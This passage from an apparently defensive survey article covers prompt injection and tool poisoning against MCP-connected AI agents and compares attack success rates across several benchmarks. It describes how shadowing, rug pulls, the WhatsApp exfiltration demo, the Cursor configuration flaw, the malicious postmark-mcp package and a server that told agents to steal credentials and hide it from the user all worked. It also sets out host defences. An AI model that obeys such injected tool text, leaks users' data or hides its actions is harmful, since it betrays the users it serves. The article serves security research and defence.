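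Fable 5's figure excludes errors, many of which occurred when the provider's content filter stopped the request before the model produced any output. Counting every error as a success for the attacker would raise its attack success rate to 13.5%. It is unlikely that every error was a success, since an attacker steals nothing through a blocked request, but a filter that stops the whole task also leaves the user's work unfinished.

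Claude Sonnet 5 was vulnerable in only 10 cells, or 1.9%. In four of them, it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call the attacker wanted. A tester who reads only the agent's explanation, or a monitor that only searches transcripts for warnings, could count these as successful defences. These four cases are compatible with Anthropic's report that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

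### What a success rate means

Most of the tested combinations either work reliably or fail reliably, so the 22.9% success rate mainly measures the share of scenarios that work, not the chance that any given attack will work. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran the whole experiment twice, 93.5% of combinations had the same outcome both times. If every combination had an independent 22.9% chance of being vulnerable on each run, only about 65% would have matched. Giving each model its own fixed chance raises the expected figure to only about 70%.

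This difference favours the attacker. Suppose attacks on a model always succeed in two of 45 scenarios and never in the others. The average success rate is 4.4%, but an attacker who uses one of those two scenarios will always succeed. Someone attacking users of a public model can test many tool descriptions on a private copy of the setup and publish only one that works. The average is therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a determined attacker will achieve.

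The evidence is less clear for the most resistant models. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had only 20 vulnerable cells between them, while 635 cells in the whole study changed outcome between the runs. Their few failures could come from attacks that work reliably or could be rare accidents, and the pooled agreement figure doesn't show which.

In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, attack success varied greatly with the setting and the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have reached 98% after 20, so here too some cases must have been much harder than others. Safeguards reduced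 the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

An attack with a low success rate can still succeed many times if it is tried often enough. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public competition in which several common strategies each succeeded in 3.4% of attempts. Participants tried one of these, impersonating an authority or the user, 111,270 times, which at that rate gives about 3,800 successes.

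### Limits of the July experiment

All the tasks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study began with a single user message. A longer conversation gives an attacker more chances to influence the agent, but it also gives the user more chances to notice, so it is unclear whether the study overstates or understates the risk in longer conversations. The researchers mainly measured data theft, using a server set up to receive the stolen data. That server would not have detected an altered stock price or a deleted file.

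The attack texts came from published techniques and were the same for every model. Some models may have seen similar texts in training and learned to recognise them, in which case their rates would understate how often new attacks succeed. An attacker could also rewrite the texts after each failure, which the researchers didn't do. On the other hand, users rarely install a server whose only purpose is to steal a planted secret, so the overall rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary installations go wrong.

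In five frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, the researchers' own test code merged the two tool lists and kept the malicious definition whenever two tools had the same name. They did this because the frameworks' adapters would otherwise fail or drop a definition. A host that keeps the trusted tool could have a lower rate in those cases.

Finally, eight of the model names had no fixed version, so repeating the experiment could test different models under the same names. An organisation that relies on a low rate should repeat its own tests when the model changes, even if the tools stay the same.

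### Why earlier tests gave higher figures

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, built 1,348 attack cases from 45 real servers and 353 real tools. Each case added one poisoned tool to a server's legitimate ones. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, with a high of 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed an input of a legitimate call, as in the email demonstration, worked best, averaging 46.7%. The researchers suggest that these are harder for a model to detect because the tool being called still matches the user's request.

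*MCPTox* scored the tool calls that models wrote without confirming that the calls had any effect. A call can fail because the host blocks it, an input is invalid or the framework never sends it, as often happened in AG2. Scoring calls this way can therefore overstate the harm. It can also miss harm that would have developed after the agent read a tool's result.

The two studies also treat calls to the malicious tool differently. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent used a legitimate tool to carry it out. If the agent called the malicious tool itself, they recorded a failure, and 18.9% of failures were of this kind. Shaikh and Montaruli counted many such calls as successes. The gap between 72.8% and 49.7% therefore doesn't measure how many intended calls fail in practice, especially as the studies used different models.

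*MCPXKIT* implements many of the 31 attack types in its classification and reports success rates from ten runs of each. Shadowing worked in eight of ten runs against a weather tool and seven of ten against a tool for fetching web pages. With so few runs, eight successes are compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%.

The same study describes an attack that only a joint test could find. An adding tool's description got the agent to put private data in an extra input called "sidenote". A separate division tool had an input of the same name, with no explanation. The agent applied what it had learned from the adding tool and put private data there too. Attacks that combined tools in this way worked in three of ten runs.

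*MCP-SafetyBench* tested 13 models on 245 tasks that could take several steps, and found attack success rates from 29.8% to 48.2%. About a quarter of the attacks came through the host or the user's request instead of a server, so these rates cover more than poisoned tools. When Zong and colleagues added a safety warning to the user's request in the same benchmark, the overall rate fell only from 39.9% to 38.7%, a difference that could easily be chance, and some kinds of attack became more successful.

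| Study | What counted as a successful attack | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (*MCPTox*) | The model wrote a harmful call to a legitimate tool | 36.5% on average, up to 72.8% |
| *MCPXKIT* | The agent used the malicious tool or produced the result it called for | 70% to 80% for shadowing |
| Zong and colleagues | An automated check found the attack's effect in the run | 29.8% to 48.2%, depending on the model |
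| Shaikh and Montaruli | The agent made the attacker's call, or the receiving server logged a request | 0.4% to 49.7%, depending on the model |

The benchmarks also test different mixes of attacks. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, list 23 kinds of attack on MCP systems and judge that *MCPTox* fully covers five and *MCP-SafetyBench* four. They also note that the benchmarks classify attacks in incompatible ways. This makes the falling figures from 2025 to 2026 weak evidence of progress. Differences between models within one study are much more informative.

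Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI evaluations, lists a version of *MCPTox* that readers can run on a newer model. In this version, another model judges success, and the scores may not match the original ones exactly.

### Results for newer models

Developers have continued to report progress since the July experiment. On 3 August, OpenAI reported average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for indirect prompt injection, in which the attack comes through other people's text, against its three GPT-5.6 models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded much less often, at a rate of about 0.05% for one of these models.

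These tests covered malicious text in material such as emails, web pages and tool responses, so they may reveal little about poisoned tool definitions. Wang and colleagues moved attack texts written for tool outputs into tool descriptions, where the texts succeeded against Qwen3-8B only 0.1% of the time. The *MCPTox* texts, which were written for descriptions, succeeded 41.8% of the time.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, had the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. This supports Fable 5's strong performance in July. But by 1 September, Anthropic had introduced a successor, Claude Fable 5.1, in a *System Card* (2026). Published tests will often cover a model that users have since replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions, when discussing alignment tests, that the absence of observed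 failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Will better models solve the problem?

The best evidence that today's attack texts might stop working comes from successive models by one developer. In the July tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was vulnerable in 14.5% of cells and Sonnet 5 in 1.9%. If other developers make similar progress, many of these texts will fail.

Greater capability alone doesn't have this effect. Mistral Large 2 had a rate of 21.6%, while its successor, Mistral Large 3, had one of 43.7%. In *MCPTox*, turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised its rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. Zong and colleagues found that models that completed more tasks tended to resist fewer attacks, although they tested only 13 models and measured task success during the attacks. A model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following an attacker's instructions, unless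 its developer has trained it to distinguish them from legitimate ones.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that training can't completely remove the problem, because whether an action is appropriate can depend on facts the agent can't check. For example, a tool description might say that company policy is to copy all outgoing mail to an archive address. The policy may be real, in which case the agent should follow it, or an attacker may have invented it. If the agent sees exactly the same information in both cases, it has the same probability, p, of sending the copy in both.

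When the policy is false, p is the chance that the attack works. When the policy is genuine, 1 − p is the chance that the agent wrongly refuses. The two error rates add up to 1:

p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two error rates must therefore be 50% or more. Making the model more suspicious lowers the first rate but raises the second, and making it more intelligent doesn't change their sum. A company may still prefer one error to the other, since a missing archive copy is usually less serious than a stolen email.

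The proof is simple, and the dispute is about how often its condition holds. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment. Many attacks in the July experiment were easy to recognize because they involved a request for a secret file unrelated to the task. A better model can learn to reject those without refusing anything legitimate, which is probably why the rates fell so far.

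Their experiments suggest that attackers could move to less obvious texts. The researchers gave an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 tasks that didn't authorise it to send anything. Ordinary emails with false claims of permission succeeded in 0.67% of cases. A second instance of the same model then acted as the attacker and rewrote the emails in response to the assistant's behaviour. It had up to three series of 15 attempts at each of 150 scenarios and succeeded in 96.7% of them. Its most common method was to invent an earlier message in which the user had given permission. The best emails, unchanged, also worked against GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and against Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

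This is strong evidence that a low rate against fixed texts doesn't predict resistance to an attacker who adapts. It's weaker evidence about tool descriptions, because the attacks were in emails. The attacking instance could also read the assistant's system prompt, which told the assistant to act without asking the user for confirmation. That instruction removed one of the easiest ways to check whether the permission was genuine.

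Asking the user, verifying a sender's identity or looking up the company's mail settings can each give the agent information that differs between the honest and the false case, and the theorem then no longer applies to those two cases. For example, a host that took the archive address only from the company's own settings could ignore the address in the tool's description, whichever model it was running.

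## Limiting what one tool can do to another

A host can limit what a tool's text can change, so that a hostile description does less damage even when the model follows it. The available designs block different ways one tool can influence another, and each also prevents some useful work.

Suppose a user has installed a document tool, a mail tool and a currency converter, each from a different supplier. The user asks an agent to read a contract and email a summary to Priya, a colleague. Hostile text could come from the converter's description, the document tool's description, or the contract itself, which an outsider may have written.

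| Design | Influence it removes | Cost in this task |
|---|---|---|
| Load only the tools the task needs | The converter's description never reaches the model | None, if the host picks the right tools |
| Use a separate session for each supplier | The model doesn't see the document tool's description when it writes the email | The user or the host has to carry the summary across |
| Fix the plan before reading untrusted text | The contract can't add steps or change the recipient | The agent can't choose new steps after reading the contract |
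| Track where data came from | The contract's contents can't go to a forbidden destination | Someone has to write correct rules for every tool |
| Withdraw tools after reading untrusted text (a fence) | Hostile text can't trigger a call to a withdrawn tool | The agent can't send the email unless the host makes an exception |

None of these designs checks facts. If the document tool returns an altered contract, Priya will receive an accurate summary of the wrong text.

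### Loading only the tools a task needs

The easiest measure is to leave the converter out of the session, since this task doesn't need it. This also saves money, because the model has less text to process. *Think Twice Before You Act* found that filtering out irrelevant tools cut the text processed from 0.84 million to 0.49 million tokens, or word fragments, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with injected attacks. But attacks through tool descriptions still succeeded fairly often.

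The host can also change which tools the model sees during a task. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) proposes hiding tools that can send, delete or pay unless the next step requires them and a trusted source has confirmed a stated condition. In the contract task, the host would withhold the mail tool until the user had confirmed Priya's address. While reading the contract, the agent would therefore have no mail tool with which to follow an injected instruction to email a stranger. In the paper's tests, this eliminated injected calls to the withheld tools without stopping legitimate tasks, but the protection failed when injected text could forge the confirmation.

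The contract is still in the context when the mail tool appears, and can influence the email's recipient or body. Iyer and Suresh Babu say their method doesn't prevent bad inputs to an authorised tool. They also assume that attackers can't alter tool definitions, so their guarantee doesn't cover a poisoned description of the document tool. *ToolFence* (2026) addresses attacks in which an allowed tool receives an input chosen by the attacker, and reports that its checks substantially reduced them on the AgentDojo benchmark.

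Something also has to choose the tools. If a model chooses them by reading every description, an attacker can write a description that promotes their own tool, as happened with the tool filter in *Les Dissonances*.

### Separate sessions for separate suppliers

MCP doesn't isolate servers from one another by default, as Shen and colleagues point out, but a user can isolate them by hand. The user would ask for the summary in a session with only the document server, then paste it into a new session with only the mail server. The document tool's description could still distort the summary, but it wouldn't be in the model's context when the model writes the email.

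The summary still passes into the mail session, and it might contain an instruction copied from the contract. The user can read it before pasting it. A host that automated the transfer could insert the summary into the email without showing it to the model in the mail session. Either way, the arrangement is tedious for tasks that move back and forth between suppliers.

IsolateGPT automates this separation and uses a central hub to coordinate the tools. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on it using two taxi apps that calculate fares. A hostile description from one app got the hub's planner to leave out the rival app. The hub also read the apps' raw outputs, and a hostile output got it to report an inflated fare for the rival. Separate sandboxes therefore give little protection against this kind of influence if a central model still reads the text from all the tools.

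*Think Twice Before You Act* proposes Tool-Guard, a defence that separates tools only when a call looks suspicious. Before each call, a model checks whether the call fits the user's request and the steps so far, and whether the call's inputs come from the request or earlier results. Neither check uses the tool descriptions.

Suppose the converter's description leads the agent to address Priya's email to a stranger. The address appears in neither the request nor the contract, so the call fails. Tool-Guard moves the mail tool to a separate list and plans the step again with two queries. One shows the model only the mail tool's description, and the other shows it all the other tools' descriptions. The model can now address the email without reading the converter's description.

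With GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded in 10.31% of AgentDojo tests without Tool-Guard and in none with it. When an automated attacker that knew the defence rewrote the descriptions, the rate with Tool-Guard was at most 2.06%. Most of this protection comes from the checks. In a test with GPT-4o, the checks alone let through 2.06% of attacks, the same as the full system. Separating the tools as well let agents under attack finish more of the work that the checks had interrupted, raising task completion from 26.80% to 58.76%. An agent with the full system took about 3.7 times as long as an undefended one.

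Tool-Guard may be weaker against hostile outputs. An address in the contract counts as an earlier result, so an instruction to copy the email to that address could pass the check on inputs. Only the check against the user's request could then block it.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

In a plan-then-execute design, the agent decides on its steps before it reads any tool results. *SPA* (2026), a study of agents that keep data between requests, describes how a well-known design called CaMeL does this. One model turns the user's request into a program, and a second, quarantined model processes untrusted content without being able to change that program. For the contract task, the program might be:

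```
contract = read_document("contract.pdf")
summary = summarise(contract)
send_email("Priya", summary)
```

An instruction hidden in the contract can distort the summary, but it can't add a line to the program or replace Priya as the recipient.

This protection can fail if the planner reads the tool definitions before writing the program, because a hostile description can then influence the program itself. According to the *ACE* paper's comparison, IsolateGPT and an earlier plan-based design called f-Secure both protect the plan only if the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

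ACE prevents tool descriptions from influencing the plan because its planner never reads them. The planner defines abstract tools, such as one that loads documents and one that summarises text, and writes a program that uses them. When ACE later matches these to installed tools, it judges each possible match independently, so one tool's description can't affect how another tool is judged. Before running the program, ACE checks it against rules about which data may go where. Li and colleagues report that ACE stopped every attack in InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected instructions in tool outputs.

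A hostile tool can still be chosen as a match, as the fake fare tool in *Les Dissonances* was. In the contract task, a fake mail tool could receive the summary without changing the plan. A host could prevent this by having the user specify the mail server in the host's settings.

A fixed plan works badly when the next step depends on what the agent finds. If the user asks the agent to read a contract and do whatever it requires, the planner can't write a useful plan until the agent has read the contract. ACE's programs can include branches and loops, but the planner has to foresee them. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that researchers had so far applied such designs only to simple settings with a small, well-defined set of actions whose side effects were known in advance.

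### Tracking where data came from

A host can also let the agent choose its steps but restrict where data may go. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, attach a budget to every value, meaning a list of the destinations it may still reach. When a tool combines values, the result gets this budget:

budget of the result = the tool's own limit ∩ the budgets of all its inputs

The symbol ∩ means that only destinations on every list remain. Suppose the contract may go only to the user's screen and company email addresses, while a public exchange rate may go anywhere. If the summarising tool adds no limit, a summary that uses both may go only where the contract may go. ChainCaps would let the agent email the summary to Priya. It would block an email to an outside attacker, even if a hostile tool description had led the model to write that call.

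Permissions can therefore shrink along a chain of calls but never grow. ChainCaps runs as a proxy between the agent and its servers and checks the budgets before any call that has an outside effect. Because each step can only remove destinations from the list, the researchers can prove that any call allowed without a special release goes to a destination permitted by every source that contributed to the call's inputs. This guarantee holds however many tools the chain contains, and approving each tool separately can't provide it.

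The proxy can't detect which words in the context influenced the model's next call, so it treats everything the model writes as if it depended on everything the model has read. After reading the contract, the agent couldn't email even a public exchange rate to an outside client in the same session. Resetting the budget between tasks reduced such unnecessary blocks from 45% to 20% in a set of difficult harmless scenarios.

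The main experiment used 82 tasks, 56 with attacks and 26 without, and ran each three times on five models. Attack success rates ranged from 25.2% to 67.8% without ChainCaps and from 0% to 4.8% with it. Agents still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks, and the proxy typically added 0.13 milliseconds to a call. The researchers chose tasks that concentrate on dangerous combinations of tools, so the rates don't estimate how often ordinary use goes wrong.

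Some of the remaining failures involved scripts that the agent saved and ran later, or data that moved through shell commands, which the proxy can't fully monitor. The guarantee also requires that every tool has correct rules and that the servers are honest, since a hostile server could hide where it sends data.

Even then, a budget controls only destinations. If the rules let the contract go to any email address, the redirected email gets through. If they allow only company addresses, the hostile text could still redirect the contract to the wrong colleague.

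Data can also leak through a decision. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that asks a quarantined model about the user's private notes and an attacker's email, then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both digits are public, so labels on the data allow the agent to send either one. But the attacker's email can make the answer depend on the notes, and the digit then reveals something about them. CaMeL has a stricter mode that also labels values by the decisions that led to them, which should prevent this leak, although Dongol did not model that mode.

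*APPA* (2026) tries to make tracking less disruptive by offering the agent ways to recover from a blocked flow instead of abandoning the task. It reports no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, with utility between 64.2% and 91%.

### One wrong rule can leave a way out

How well ChainCaps works depends largely on the quality of its manifests, the rules that describe what each tool reads and where its output may go. In a test by Jiang and colleagues, expert manifests blocked every attack and let every harmless task finish, while naive ones blocked 27.3% of attacks and let half the harmless tasks finish.

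A high blocking rate can also hide an unsafe set of tools. Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, points out that one wrong rule is enough to let private data out. If each of S private sources independently has a wrong rule with probability p, the chance that at least one lets data out is:

1 − (1 − p)^S

With p at 8%, the rules block 92% of attacks on average whatever the number of tools. The chance of an opening depends heavily on that number:

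| Tools in the set | Private sources among them | Attacks blocked | Chance of at least one opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 92% | 22% |
| 50 | 15 | 92% | 71% |
| 200 | 60 | 92% | 99% |

To keep the chance of an opening below 5% with 60 independent sources, each rule could have an error rate of only about 0.09%.

In practice, an author tends to repeat the same mistakes. Karunanithi had 15 language models write manifests and found that their errors clustered by model. At an 8% error rate, a 200-tool set with this pattern of errors would have about a 35% chance of an opening. That is much lower than 99%, but when such a set fails, it usually has more openings.

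Karunanithi then had the models write manifests for 114 real tools from four MCP servers. The manifests blocked 89% of attacks on average, but nine of the 15 complete sets contained an opening. When the models also received a written policy to follow, six sets still did. With the policy, the three most capable models made one relevant error in 279 decisions, and that error left an opening in a set that blocked 92 of 93 attacks.

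An opening is a path that the controls would allow, though an attacker might never find it. Someone choosing a set of tools should still ask whether any opening exists, as well as what share of attacks the controls block. The test has to cover every way data can leave. In simulated 200-tool sets, testing web requests alone found openings in 30% of sets, while testing email and files as well found them in 99%.

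### Relative security

A fence withdraws tools from an agent once the agent has read untrusted text. Whether a fence works depends on which disclosures count as failures. An assistant that sends a user's free times to anyone who requests a meeting reveals private data by design, so a ban on all disclosure would rule out a useful agent.

Dongol instead compares the real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. A leak is a pair of private values that the attacker can tell apart by watching the agent's messages. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent, though the text that causes the leak may differ between the two.

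Suppose an attacker emails the meeting assistant an instruction to send the user's calendar, and the assistant obeys. This behavior is relatively secure, because the attacker could have got the same calendar with a genuine meeting request. If the assistant also sends a password reset code, it fails the test, because no email would make the reference agent send one.

The criterion can accept an agent that leaks more than it was designed to. For example, an agent might be designed to tell a sender whether a guessed code is correct. If an injected instruction made it send the whole code, it would still count as relatively secure, because a sender could already distinguish any two codes in the reference agent by guessing one of them. Dongol defines a stricter version that rejects this case, and the proof of the fence theorem also holds for that version.

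Relative security is not compositional. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent is secure with either an inbox tool or a tool for fetching web pages alone, but leaks information when it has both.

### The fence theorem

Dongol used the proof checker Isabelle/HOL to prove the fence theorem. Under this theorem, an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if no later than the first untrusted read the host permanently withdraws every tool an injected instruction could call.

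The proof uses the fact that the real agent differs from the reference agent only in the extra calls that injected instructions cause. If the host silently denies all of those calls, an attacker sees the same messages from both agents.

The theorem makes several assumptions about the attack:

- Each injected instruction causes a single call, and only to a withdrawn tool.
- The model may obey at any time, but on a schedule that doesn't depend on private data or on which calls the host denies.
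- The attacker sees the content and order of the messages that reach it, but not their timing. A difference in the number of messages doesn't count as a leak by itself.

The host must also have a trusted program carry out the plan, and must pass every call and every untrusted read through its controls. Attackers must not be able to see denied calls or write to sources that the host treats as trusted. If the agent starts a new session, nothing from earlier untrusted text may remain in the model's context or memory.

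The host has to restrict the agent's tools before or during the first read of untrusted content. If the agent reads a contract and the host withdraws the mail tool one step later, instructions injected into the contract can trigger a call to that tool in between.

### Why a fence around the hostile server fails

Dongol applies the theorem to shadowing. At the start of the session, the agent reads a hostile server's description, which contains an instruction to send the user's message to the attacker through a trusted mail server. Revoking only the hostile server's tools does not stop this attack, because the harmful call goes through the trusted server. In the contract task, a host that disabled the converter after loading its description could still send the summary to a stranger.

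A fence stops the attack if it withdraws every tool except the one that sends mail to the user's chosen recipient, assuming the injected instructions don't use that tool.

The model simplifies real attacks in three ways. In the related tool-poisoning example, the private key is already in the agent's memory, but a real agent would first have to read it from a file. Each recipient has a separate mail tool, while a real mail tool takes the address as an input. The injected instruction causes an additional email, whereas in Invariant Labs' demonstration the agent changed the recipient of the email the user had requested.

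The last difference matters most. In Dongol's model, a trusted program sends the planned email to the right person, and the fence blocks only the extra one. On a host where the language model writes the call itself, the fence would prevent the theft by blocking the altered email, but Priya would receive nothing.

Dongol's framework also excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan to compare with. Most of the attacks on MCP tools discussed so far involve agents of this kind. The framework covers leaks, so it doesn't address an injected instruction that deletes a file without revealing anything. It also excludes tools whose replies depend on the agent's call, such as a search engine run by the attacker. The paper's scope statement excludes tool poisoning too, citing work on attacks that influence which tool an agent selects, yet its appendix models poisoned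 descriptions. The shadowing result is therefore best read as covering descriptions that trigger extra calls, but not those that influence which tool the agent selects.

### What a fence costs when descriptions come first

If the host trusts all the tool descriptions, every tool in the contract task works until the agent reads the contract. The fence then blocks the mail tool, so the agent can summarise the contract but can't email the summary.

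If the host treats tool descriptions as untrusted, its restrictions on tool use apply before the agent has done anything. Suppose the user has installed 20 tools and the contract task needs two of them. The host has to make exceptions for reading the contract and emailing Priya, while the other 18 tools remain unusable for the whole session. In effect, the host is enforcing a fixed list of permitted actions, which it must work out from the user's request before the model reads any description.

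Each exception also leaves a gap in the theorem's protection. If the document tool accepts any text as a file name, a hostile description could get the agent to put private data in the name, and the document supplier would receive it. The host would have to permit only the exact name "contract.pdf" and limit the mail tool to Priya's address.

Dongol proves that a host can safely restore the other tools in a new session, but if the host loads the same descriptions again, the fence closes immediately and blocks them again. To avoid this, the host can load only descriptions from suppliers it trusts, or use a planner like ACE's that doesn't read descriptions.

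Anyone evaluating a fence has to measure separately how many tasks the agent still completes, because relative security doesn't measure this. The reference agent loses the same tools, so a host that denied every call would pass perfectly.

### Approving an exact call

An approval prompt can make the mail tool available again after the agent has read the contract, provided the approval covers a specific call. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves one use of a mail tool, but an injected instruction gets the agent to send private data to the attacker before the planned email goes out. The host then blocks the email the user wanted because the approval has already been used.

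If the user instead approves the exact recipient and text, the host allows only that email. Dongol proves that this is relatively secure against injected emails when the attacker sees only the messages and the model doesn't keep obeying injected instructions forever. An attacker who can also measure timing may learn whether some private text matches the approved email, because an injected copy can go out slightly earlier than planned.

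For the contract task, the host would show Priya's address and the whole summary, then refuse to send any email that differed from what it showed. The user would have to read the summary before it goes out, which is reasonable for one email but not for hundreds. A host that shortened either field in the dialog would lose much of the benefit.

### What annotations can add to a host's rules

Most of these designs depend on knowing which tools read private data, return text written by outsiders or send data out. MCP annotations can supply some of this information. In the contract task, an annotation might mark the document tool as open-world, meaning that it deals with outside parties. Once the agent had used that tool, the host could treat the session as exposed to untrusted text and require approval for any tool that can send data out.

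The Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest similar rules, such as blocking open-world tools in sessions that have accessed private data. In March 2026 they were considering five proposals for new or related annotations, including ones for unsafe outputs and secrets. Several were meant to help hosts recognise when a session contained all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Annotations can also support simpler controls, such as letting users filter tools. The maintainers describe GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had enabled, as the closest existing example.

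Because servers supply their own annotations, a hostile document server could label itself closed to outside parties, and a host that relied on that label would not tighten its rules after the agent read the contract. A host can reasonably tighten its rules because of an unverified annotation, since a false warning causes only some inconvenience, but it should not relax them because of one.

ChainCaps' manifests hold similar information, but they protect against a hostile server only if someone other than that server writes or checks them. Even a correct label has no effect until the host acts on it. The maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing to guarantee that a tool can't send data out. The host can block network access for a local document server. It can't do this for a remote one, so the remaining control is to limit what the agent sends to that server.

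## When a tool changes after it was approved

An approval is a decision about a tool as it was at the time. To recognise the tool later, the host has to store something about it, such as its name or address. That detail can stay the same while the tool changes, which makes a rug pull possible.

### What an approval attaches to

Hosts and companies record approvals in several ways, and each leaves something out:

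| What the record contains | What can change while the record still matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a server or configuration entry | The command, code, descriptions and address behind the name | An attacker swaps the command under a name approved in Cursor |
| Whole configuration entry | The release of a package that the entry names without a version number, or anything at a remote address | A remote operator rewrites a tool's description |
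| Tool definition | The code that runs when the agent calls the tool | A new release of an email tool copies every message to its developer |
| Package version | Text that the program downloads or switches on later | A server adds hidden instructions after three calls |
| Remote address | The code, the descriptions and the owner of the address | Someone buys a domain that a supplier has abandoned |

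A host's ability to detect a change depends on what changed. A new description has to pass through the host to reach the model, so the host can compare it with the old one. The host can detect new code behind an unchanged description only if the code runs on the user's machine. A new operator or address can give someone else the user's data even if the description and code stay the same. MCP offers little help with this because it doesn't require servers to prove their identity cryptographically. As Shen and colleagues point out, hosts trust a server based only on its web address or its location on the user's computer.

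### A description that changed on the second launch

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined a delayed change with shadowing. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for the user's WhatsApp account and to an attacker's server, whose only tool returned a random fact of the day. The user approved this tool while its description was still a single harmless sentence.

The second time the attacker's server started, it returned a different description for the same tool. The new description reused the false proxy story from the email demonstration, this time with the attacker's phone number. It also included a false claim that the proxy needed a copy of recent chats to confirm the user's identity. When the user next sent a message, the agent sent it to the attacker along with the chat history in its context. Again, the agent never had to call the attacker's tool.

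Because of the delay, the user never saw the harmful text. Some hosts showed a tool's description at installation but did not tell users about later changes. An attacker could also switch the description briefly or only for certain users, so an investigator who requested the tool list afterwards might find only the harmless version.

Willison concluded that hosts should show users the initial tool descriptions and alert them to any change. He considered rug pulls of this kind preventable, although he knew of no convincing solution to prompt injection in general.

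In a second experiment, Invariant Labs stole the user's WhatsApp contacts without an attacker-controlled server. The researchers sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions, which the agent read when it listed recent chats. They found this slightly harder than changing a tool's description. No tool definition had changed, so a host that compared definitions would not have detected the attack.

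### A changed command under an approved name

Cursor lets a project include a configuration file that lists MCP servers. Each entry has a name and, for a local server, the command that starts it. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor asked the user to approve an entry once and afterwards checked only its name.

An attacker who could edit a shared repository would first add an entry with a harmless command, such as one that prints a line of text. After a colleague opened the project and approved the entry, the attacker would replace its command but keep its name. Cursor would run the new command without asking, and again each time the colleague opened the project. In the researchers' demonstration, the new command gave the attacker remote control of the colleague's computer.

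This attack does its damage when Cursor starts the server, before the model has read any of the server's text, so even a model that resists every prompt injection would not prevent it.

The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-54136* record lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected. The attacker needed write access to the repository or to the user's files. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10.

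In the corrected version, even an added space in the configuration triggers a new approval prompt. Commands and arguments can therefore no longer be changed without one. But the operator of a remote server can still change everything at its address while the configuration entry stays the same.

### One added line in an email package

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The server, postmark-mcp, was an npm package that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Its developer had copied the code from Postmark's public repository and published it under the same name. Postmark says it had no involvement and had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident.

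The releases before 1.0.16 worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

The result resembles the shadowing attack that adds a bcc recipient, but here the model's call was correct. The package added the extra recipient after the call left the host, so even an approval dialog that showed every input in full would have looked normal. Koi Security reports that nothing else changed in that release, which means a fingerprint of the tool's definition would still have matched.

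Accounts differ on how long the developer spent building trust. Koi Security describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily work, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. The Hacker News (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. If these dates are right, the developer published all the harmless releases within two days, so a large number of versions is weak evidence of a long track record.

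Koi Security reports 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643. Koi Security guessed that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, they would have leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails daily. None of these figures is a count of actual victims, and some of the downloads must have been of the harmless versions.

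The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi Security contacted them. This stopped new installations, but existing copies kept running. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, published its entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September, nine days after the harmful release.

### A server that changed after three calls

A server can change its descriptions without any change to its code. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 involving a server called productivity-suite, which offered one tool for formatting text and one for summarising it. The server counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, changed its replies to requests for the tool list and for prompts, which are ready-made templates that MCP servers can also offer. The new text directed the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other sensitive files,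 and to hide this from the user.

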